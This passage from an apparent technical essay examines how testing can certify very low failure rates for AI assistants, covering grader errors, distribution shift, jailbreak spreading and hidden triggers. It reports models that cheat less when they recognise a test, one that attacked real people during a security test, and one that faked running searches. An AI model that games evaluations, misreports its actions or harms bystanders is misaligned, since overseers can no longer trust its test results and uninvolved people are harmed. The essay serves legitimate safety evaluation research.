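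False positives can make a good candidate fail, as an example from disease control shows. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a tapeworm test that wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. Officials want 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people in a region are infected. With 100 samples, a region with no infections has only an 8.7% chance of passing. With 7,500 samples, the chance rises to 93.2%, and a region can have up to 325 positive results and still pass.

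### Reviewing the flagged responses

The tester can usually do better by checking the flags. Meletis and colleagues explain that when an infection is rare or absent, officials investigate every positive result until it is confirmed or refuted. They can then treat the false-alarm rate of the whole process as zero.

A tester can do the same with an automated grader followed by a human reviewer. In a test of 900 million short chats, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 900,000 flags. At a minute each, reviewing them takes 15,000 hours, which is a year's work for seven or eight people. Having people grade every response would take a thousand times as long.

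Review also lets the tester set the automated grader to flag anything doubtful, which catches more of the real failures, because a false alarm takes only a minute to review. But a reviewer can dismiss a real failure by mistake, and reviewers who see thousands of false alarms for each real failure may well become less careful. If the grader catches 90% of failures and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, the process catches 85.5%.

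### Measuring the grader's own errors

To measure s and f, testers compare the grader's marks with human labels on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these estimates to correct the measured rate:

estimated p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which dates from 1978, by rearranging the equation for the flagged share. When s is close to f, the grader barely distinguishes failures from successes, so the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

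Calibration sets are often small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On the calibration set, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, an estimated false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flags a smaller share of pairs than that. This is reasonable for a common event, but a grader with the same error rates could not distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

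At 95% confidence, the classifier's true detection rate could be as low as 79%, compared with the measured 87%. A certifier with a similar grader would then need only about 10% more trials. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%, which would matter far more without a second review.

Feng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their threshold and find a substantial gap between their practical method and an ideal version that knows the grader's error rates exactly. In their main illustration, 100 human labels support 10,000 automated ones, but the highest acceptable failure rate is 25%. The same approach works badly for rare failures. With a target of 1 in 10,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, people would have to label about 330,000 good responses for the calibration set before a flawless system had even a 50% chance of passing, however many automated trials the tester ran.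 Having people grade 30,000 trials directly would take much less labeling.

Measuring a grader's detection rate requires real failures. To show at 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 90% of them, a tester needs 29 failures with none missed. Showing that it catches at least 99% takes 299, again with none missed. If the system fails once in 10,000 interactions, finding 299 failures by random sampling would require humans to grade about 3 million responses. Testers can instead write failures by hand or take them from a less safe model, but those may be easier for the grader to recognize. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, this shortcut assumes that the grader behaves the same way on every model.

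People could also check the grader by reading a random sample of the responses it did not flag. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these are missed failures, they would have to read about 30,000 without finding one, which is as much human grading as the original test would have needed without the automated grader.

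## Does a bound from testing hold in deployment?

Even with independent trials and a perfect grader, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only on the test distribution. To bound the rate on any other mix of inputs, the certifier needs an assumption about how that mix relates to the test distribution.

Kaur shows this with an extreme case. Suppose an assistant fails on only one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test distribution but makes up nearly all real traffic. The assistant will almost certainly show no failures in testing, then fail nearly every time someone uses it.

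To state the gap exactly, let q(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x, and let T(x) and D(x) be that input's share of the test distribution and the deployment distribution. The two failure rates are

p_test = Σ T(x) × q(x)

p_deploy = Σ D(x) × q(x)

A test gives an upper bound, p̄, on the first sum, but the certifier wants a bound on the second. The failure probabilities q(x) are the same in both only if the tester runs the system as users will get it, with the same instructions, tools and decoding settings (which control how random each word choice is). Even then, the shares may differ between the two sums.

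### Two assumptions that link testing to deployment

Suppose no input is more than W times as common in deployment as in testing, so that D(x) ≤ W × T(x) for every x. Substituting this into the second sum gives

p_deploy ≤ Σ W × T(x) × q(x) = W × p_test ≤ W × p̄

The upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises by a factor of W. To certify a target rate p0, the tester has to bring p̄ down to p0/W, which takes about 3W/p0 trials with no failures.

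For example, suppose 2% of the chat assistant's test prompts are in Spanish but 10% of real requests are, and that within each language the test prompts have the same mix as the real requests. Spanish is five times as common in deployment as in testing, so W = 5. After 30,000 clean trials, the ceiling is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the tester needs 150,000 clean trials to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The factor of five covers the possibility that every failure is in Spanish. Only 600 of the 30,000 trials were in Spanish, so the ceiling for Spanish requests is 0.5%. If Spanish requests, which are 10% of traffic, fail at that rate, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000.

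A tester who knew the true share could have made 10% of the prompts Spanish and avoided the penalty. But W has to hold for every input, not just the categories someone thought to count. Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so matching the languages and topics of real traffic is not enough if users phrase their requests differently from the test prompts.

If some deployment inputs never occur in testing, no value of W is large enough. Suppose instead that a share ε of deployment traffic is absent from the test distribution, and that the remaining traffic follows it. The failure rate on the remaining traffic is at most p̄. On the absent traffic it could be anything up to 100%, so

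p_deploy ≤ (1 − ε) × p̄ + ε

Suppose the developer tests the assistant only on plain text, but 1% of real requests come with an attached file. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in deployment is 0.0099% + 1%, or about 1 in 99, because every request with a file might fail. At that rate, 300 million interactions could include about 3 million failures.

| Clean trials | Ceiling if the distributions match | Ceiling if W = 5 | Ceiling if ε = 0.01% | Ceiling if ε = 1% |
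|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0101% | 1.0001% |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 0.000005% | 0.010001% | 1.000001% |

A tester can make up for a known W by running more trials, but no number of trials can bring the ceiling on the failure rate below ε. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) therefore requires knowing that ε is below 10⁻⁸. In a deployment of 300 million interactions, this means fewer than three requests that the test could not have included. If ε is half the target, the number of failure-free trials needed doubles from 300 million to 600 million. Checking by random sampling that ε is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million real requests, all of which the test could have included.

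The certifier can lower the ceiling by testing the missing traffic separately, but only if they know what is missing. If 300 requests with attachments produce no failures, the ceiling for that 1% of traffic falls from 100% to about 1%. The overall ceiling is then about 0.025%, after dividing the 5% risk of error between the two tests.

### How benchmarks compare with real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Kaur scored the similarity of texts in two ways, by their distinctive words (TF-IDF) and by their meaning, which a small neural network represented as a list of numbers for each sentence.

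| Average similarity | By distinctive words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. Two other statistical measures of distance also showed this separation. On these measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model's good results on both are not evidence that either resembles deployment.

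The separation is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, which most users never make. The similarity scores also don't give a value for W or ε, because both depend on the worst mismatch, which an average can hide.

The comparison also doesn't cover people who attack the model on purpose. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, and that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks, which seems right because a larger benchmark lowers p̄ but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in W and ε.

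### Users who search for failures

Under both assumptions, the deployment distribution is fixed, but users who look for failures can change it. Suppose one wording always defeats the chat assistant's safeguards and would turn up by chance in one of every 100 million interactions. A user discovers it and posts it online, and 1,000 people send it 30 times each. That wording now accounts for 30,000 of the 300 million interactions, or 1 in 10,000. A certificate for a failure rate of 1 in a million would have been correct for the original traffic, but the failure rate is now 100 times the certified one.

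Here an input becomes common because the system fails on it, so a developer can't measure W before release. Anthropic's work on forecasting rare behaviors avoids this problem by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and considering only attackers who don't adapt to what they see.

Attackers who adapt have usually succeeded. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes tests in which experts got around the safeguards of every system they tried. Between model generations, the time they needed to find a general method rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. That should reduce how many users succeed on their own, but it helps less once somebody publishes the method.

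A tester can treat a whole attack campaign as one trial, as the last section described, and bound the chance that the next campaign succeeds. Kaur suggests first running the same campaign on a reference model known to have the flaw. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against a flawed model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that the model is flawed by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against either model, an unsuccessful one provides no evidence.

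These illustrative numbers show that skilled attacks can provide evidence with much less effort than running more prompts. The attack results still don't give a failure rate for deployment, which depends on how many people attack the system and whether they share what they find. Even if 1,000 attackers worked separately and were no more skilled than the testers, it would take about 3,000 unsuccessful test campaigns to show that the expected number of successes among them is at most one.

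### Triggers too rare to sample

Suppose the assistant behaves well unless a request contains a particular string of 20 letters, in which case it always fails. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so ordinary test prompts will almost certainly never include the right one. The resulting certificate still holds for ordinary traffic if the string is equally rare in deployment, because the failure will practically never happen. But someone who planted or discovered the trigger can cause the failure as often as they like.

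A trigger can also become common without an attacker. Suppose the assistant's instructions include the current date, and a fault appears only when the year is 2027. Every test in 2026 that uses the real date will miss it. From 1 January 2027, all traffic will contain a condition absent from testing, so ε is 1 and the ceiling is 100%.

Testers can vary the conditions they think of, such as the date, the user's location, or the length of the conversation. But black-box testing gives them no way to list every condition that might matter, and more prompts from the same source will leave out the same conditions.

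### Models that behave differently under test

Test prompts often contain signs that they are tests. If these signs make a model behave better, a clean test record doesn't show how it behaves with users.

Several organizations have published rates of evaluation awareness in models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI researchers' measurements from both tests and real traffic. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

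| Model and setting | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tests for scheming | Mentions an alignment evaluation in its reasoning | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2, tests for cheating on tasks | Mentions an alignment evaluation in its reasoning | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2, real ChatGPT traffic | Mentions an alignment evaluation in its reasoning | 0.018% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK tests | Discloses that it is aware of being tested | 2.3% |

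These rates come from different tests and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the models. They can also greatly understate awareness, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations more often than its predecessor (80% versus 72%) but disclosed its awareness in fewer interactions (2.3% versus 11%). Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. The copies classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. They seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

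A model's awareness that it is being tested can also be detected in its internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that could separate test prompts from deployment prompts (*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*). Chow (2026) reports that leading Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

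A model's ability to recognize a test matters to a certifier only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such recognition had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. Claude Fable 5.2 was put in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if deployment resembled the version without the line, a test that included the line would understate Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a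 factor of almost five.

Anthropic has looked for the effect of test awareness on behavior using tools that read a model's internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need to know the direction and size of the change to correct the measured failure rate.

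A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse rather than better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. So a certifier who doubts a clean record because the model suspected a test would still count a failure made under the same suspicion.

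### Why more trials of the same kind do not help

Suppose the assistant recognizes a share s of the test prompts and never fails on them, but fails at its deployment rate p on the others. The tester sees failures at a rate of (1 − s) × p, so the ceiling on p after n clean trials is

3 / [(1 − s) × n]

If the assistant recognizes 80% of the prompts as tests, 30,000 clean trials give a ceiling of 1 in 2,000 on the failure rate. At 99%, the ceiling rises to 1 in 100. If the assistant recognizes every prompt, its record will be clean whatever p and n are, so the test sets no ceiling.

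Under the formula, a tester who knows s can make up for any value below 100% by running more trials. But s can't be worked out from a clean record, and the rates at which models voice suspicion may be far below it. The prompts that the model fails to recognize as tests are also unlikely to be a random sample of what users send.

Kaur makes a more general argument from information theory. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, a tester sees only the behavior that strategy produces. If a safe model and an unsafe one both behave well under test, the tester cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Attack campaigns have the same weakness, because a campaign tested on a reference model that does not hide its flaw will look more effective than it is against a model that does.

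### Replaying real traffic

A developer can answer many of these objections by testing on real user requests, which have the right mix of languages, topics and phrasings and contain few signs of a test.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of misbehavior rates made before a model's release with the rates observed afterward. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next response, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

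OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error of these forecasts as a factor of 1.5. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least that much between models, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted it in 7. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change from the previous model in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

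Replay also made tests hard to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. This strongly supports using real traffic, although newer models may notice subtler differences.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast of about 1 in 59,000 would have met a certifier's target of 1 in 10,000, but the model went on to fail about once in 2,800 responses.

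Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service rather than to changes in what users asked. They separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations as well as on its predecessor's. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests W is modest for common kinds of misbehavior from one release to the next. The result does not bound W, because W must also cover failures outside the 20 categories.

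Outside certifiers usually can't see recent private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of real-world misbehavior rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents than for the rest. Old chats contain little of the tool use that produces these failures, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

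### What replay still misses

These studies are too small to detect very rare failures reliably. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would happen 1,500 times in 300 million interactions. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

Some traffic is missing for practical or legal reasons. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business and programming services, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If a certificate is meant to cover this traffic too, all of it counts toward ε, making ε many times larger than any target for a rare failure.

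Agents raise a further problem because their actions depend on tools. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents in which artificial responses replace any tool that can change something. This leaves the real systems' behavior, delays and side effects untested. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for OpenAI's programming agent, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. A model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the imitating model lacked this information. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that the agent fails as often with imitated tools as with real ones.

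Past traffic also reflects what people thought the old system could do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that work a system turned away never enters the record, and that changing the model can change the tasks people submit. A more capable assistant may attract people who would not have trusted the old one with medical questions, and replays of earlier conversations will not include their questions. New tools, news events and seasonal changes in use have the same effect. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

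Using the most recent conversations reduces these errors. A small trial with real users reduces them further because those users are reacting to the new system, but Anthropic points out that even a trial does not account for later changes in what people ask. Some requests depend on the new system being widely available, and developers can sample those only by starting to release it. This is one reason to release it in stages.

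## Can other evidence reduce the number of tests?

A certifier usually knows more about a system than its test results. Its developers may have followed a careful process, proved that some failures are impossible, or run earlier versions for years without trouble. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long argued about how much such evidence should count, because their regulators set limits on software failure that are too low for any practical test to confirm.

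### Failure rates that flight software cannot demonstrate

The best-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less strict than it sounds. If one critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met the limit, the fleet would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

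In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years (10 billion hours) before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would average 114 years before the first failure. Certifying the limit at 95% confidence would require three times as much testing, with no failures. They add that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten copies.

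They found one exception: a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can run ten a second, the wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A chat assistant is more like such a system than like a flight controller, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and needn't wait for users to type. Cost is the main limit on its tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for other software too. Doubts about the test equipment, and about the method of judging whether each output is correct, then become more important.

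Another hope was to extrapolate from the improvement that developers see as they repair faults. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total running time in testing rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less risk.

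Self-driving cars have the same problem. When Kalra and Paddock published their figure of 275 million miles without a death, GlobalSpec reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive enough miles. The supplements under discussion included simulators, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies.

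### What regulators accept instead

Western civil aviation regulators ask software developers to show that they followed recognized good practice, rather than to provide statistical evidence about design faults, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the software standard's explanation that existing prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

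Littlewood and Strigini accept that explanation but object to the policy, because regulators demand a very low failure rate and then approve the software on evidence that cannot establish it. The objection seems right. Good practice presumably lowers the failure rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance from British nuclear regulators that safety assessments should never assume software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. About 30,000 trials without a failure can certify that rate. A plant lowers its overall risk further by having several separate safety systems, so that one can act when another fails. Bishop and colleagues add that, for each system, the regulator wants both evidence of excellent production and independent checks that include statistical testing.

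Separate systems reduce risk greatly only if they fail on different occasions. Suppose the chat assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 interactions, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000 on its own tests. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 10 million interactions. But if the filter misses a tenth of this assistant's dangerous answers, the true rate is one in 100,000.

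Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Measuring this dependence directly requires testing the combined system, which takes as many trials as testing any other system with the same target failure rate.

### Predicting the next trials from a clean record

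Bayesian methods can combine tests with other evidence. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. They also give the probability that the next N interactions will be free of failures, which a confidence bound doesn't.

Suppose the certifier starts with a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' theorem weights each rate p by (1 − p)^n, its chance of producing that record. Multiplying by n + 1 makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that the next N trials are also clean is the average of (1 − p)^N over these weights:

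∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

When N equals n, this probability is about one half, so a chat assistant that has completed 300 million clean trials has an even chance of getting through a deployment of the same size without a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 5.7 billion clean trials, and raising it to 99% takes 29.7 billion.

However, the uniform prior describes ignorance poorly. It implies that, before any test, the chance of a failure rate below one in a million is one in a million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. With that prior, a system with n clean trials has a 71% chance of completing n more, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.9/n instead of 3/n. Two certifiers with identical test results would therefore reach different answers if they chose different priors.

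A strong prior can affect the conclusion more than the test does. Littlewood and Strigini imagine someone who sees software run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the prior that leads to this conclusion already gave the software a 46% chance before the test.

### Assuming only what the evidence supports

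*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a complete prior. The certifier needs only a few defensible beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some low value. Of the many priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that the system meets its target.

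Let θ be the prior confidence that p is at most ε, where ε is lower than the target p0. After a test with no failures, the worst prior has only two possible failure rates:

- It gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε. Any lower rate would make a clean record more likely, so the record would count for more.
- It gives probability 1 − θ to a rate just above p0. A rate between ε and p0 would meet the target, and a much higher one would probably have caused a failure in the test.

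By Bayes' theorem, the remaining doubt that the system meets the target is

(1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n]

Suppose the certifier is 90% confident beforehand that p is at most 10⁻⁹, the target is 10⁻⁸, and the system completes 10⁸ trials without a failure. A system at 10⁻⁹ has a 90.5% chance of such a record, and one just above 10⁻⁸ has a 36.8% chance. The doubt is therefore

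(0.1 × 0.368) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 4.3%

Without the prior, a 95% confidence bound would take about 3 × 10⁸ trials without a failure, three times as many. Unlike the confidence bound, the 4.3% is a probability about this particular system, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

The next table shows how the requirement changes with the prior confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁹.

| Prior confidence | Clean trials for 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁸ |
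|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | none |

The method requires more trials than the ordinary bound when prior confidence is below about 56%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the ordinary bound, a certifier needs 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A certifier who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

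Prior confidence that the failure rate p meets the target doesn't help in the worst case. If the certifier is 90% confident that p is at most the target of 10⁻⁸, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and 10% just above it. Both rates are almost equally likely to produce no failures, so the certifier is still only 90% confident after 100 million trials without a failure. The prior has to favor rates well below the target. If the certifier is 90% confident that p is at most half the target, 149 million trials without a failure are enough, but if that limit is nine tenths of the target, the number rises to 747 million.

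This worst case is strange, because few people who are 90% sure that a system meets its target also believe that, if it does, it only barely does. But a certifier who has evidence for a lower failure rate can state that as a further belief, which Zhao and colleagues' method will then take into account. Without such a statement, the method also can't support any claim of a failure rate below ε, however long the test.

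After a single failure, the method can require far more testing than the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues consider a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and a test with one death. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while their method requires 3.88 billion, even when it starts with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. When the test includes a death, the worst prior puts that 90% on the lowest rate they consider possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death during the test would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence against the favorable belief.

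### How far a clean result shifts belief

In the worked example, the odds that the system was bad were 1 to 9 before the test. The clean trials multiplied those odds by 0.368/0.905, or 0.41, leaving them at about 1 to 22. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is the chance of the result from a bad system divided by its chance from an acceptable one. The certifier's confidence in this example came mostly from the prior odds.

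Kaur wants evaluators to publish the likelihood ratio with every clean result. Kaur usually compares a failure rate p with one half as high, so each clean trial multiplies the odds of the higher rate by roughly 1 − p/2. If p is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would then lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds takes about 1.4/p clean trials, and cutting them to a tenth takes about 4.6/p.

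A failure is evidence for the higher rate, and it can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean record. One failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the 1-in-1,000 rate by 1.54. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, one failure almost doubles the odds, while a clean record lowers them by about a quarter of 1%. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. Kaur finds that the clean record is stronger evidence above that rate, because failures are then common enough to expect.

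A prior that favors safety reduces the number of clean trials needed. Kaur's regulator, who wanted the odds that the system was unsafe down to 1 to 100, needed about 9.2/p clean trials starting from even odds. Starting from odds of 1 to 9 lowers this to about 4.8/p.

However, a likelihood ratio means little unless the evaluator states both failure rates. After 100 million trials without a failure, the ratio is 0.41 for 10⁻⁸ against 10⁻⁹, but 0.61 for 10⁻⁸ against 5 × 10⁻⁹. An evaluator could make the same test look stronger by comparing against a very low failure rate.

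### Where strong prior confidence could come from

In practice, strong prior confidence has to come from evidence other than more black-box tests. Certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing takes about 3 billion clean trials, ten times as many as certifying the 10⁻⁸ target directly.

A developer's past record could reduce the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all m of the earlier products met a requirement, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next product also meets it is (m + 1)/(m + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But counting an earlier model as meeting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ requires about 3 billion interactions without a failure. The largest chat services handle that many in a day or two, but someone would have to identify the failures reliably.

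The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of similarity, and the problem seems worse for language models, because developers change the training data, training methods and model size between versions. People have also been badly wrong to trust software because of how it was developed. Bishop and colleagues give two examples from expensive, extensively checked projects. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

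Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about separate safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. A program that stops a car when an obstacle is too close can be simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. An AI agent could have a similar safeguard, such as a payment program that rejects any transfer above $100. A certifier might reasonably be very confident that the agent will never make a larger transfer, whatever its model does.

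Such a safeguard works when a simple rule can recognize the failure. The chat assistant's failure is harder to define because there are many ways to tell someone that a dangerous dose is safe, and the right dose may depend on the patient. A filter that recognizes most of these answers would probably be another trained model, which would need its own evidence that it works.

Zhao and colleagues say nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the failure rates people want from road vehicles. The same seems true of a trained model's behavior. A claim of 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would need much better support than a good development process and a few clean benchmarks.

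Even combining several kinds of evidence may help only a little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer with a good record whose new product also passes a long test. The two facts together should make the certifier more confident than either would alone, but the researchers don't expect a dramatic improvement, because each is weak evidence on its own.

### Proving part of the input space safe

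A proof can remove some inputs from the test. Ray and Thakkar divide a program's inputs into regions and use a solver, a tool for automated logical reasoning, to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout some of them. Testers then need to sample only the remaining inputs, which account for a share w of use.

If the program fails at rate p_R on the remaining inputs, its overall failure rate is w × p_R. To certify a target p0, the tester has to show that p_R is at most p0/w. By the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed from the remaining region is

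n ≈ 3w / p0

For a target failure rate of one in a billion, testing alone takes 3 billion trials without a failure. If a proof covers all but one thousandth of use, 3 million are enough, and if it covers all but one millionth, 3,000 are enough. When the uncovered share of use, w, is below the target, no tests are necessary, because the program would meet the target even if it failed on every remaining input.

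Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a small monitoring program that can fail only when its input is 50 or more. Such inputs make up 0.57% of use, and one call to the solver proves that the program is safe on the other 99.43%. Only about one ordinary test input in 176 would be 50 or more, so drawing every test input from that range makes each run 176 times as informative.

The savings depend on knowing w, the share of actual use that the proof does not cover. If the developer thinks w is 0.1% but it is really 1%, the 3 million trials certify a rate of one in 100 million instead of one in a billion. Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly and leave uncertainty about it for future work.

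Their experiments also suggest that the proofs can be difficult even for ordinary programs. They began with 601 programs from a public collection and evaluated 126, because the rest used unsupported features, had no varying input, caused errors or took too long. Their method determined the failure rate exactly for 59 of the 126.

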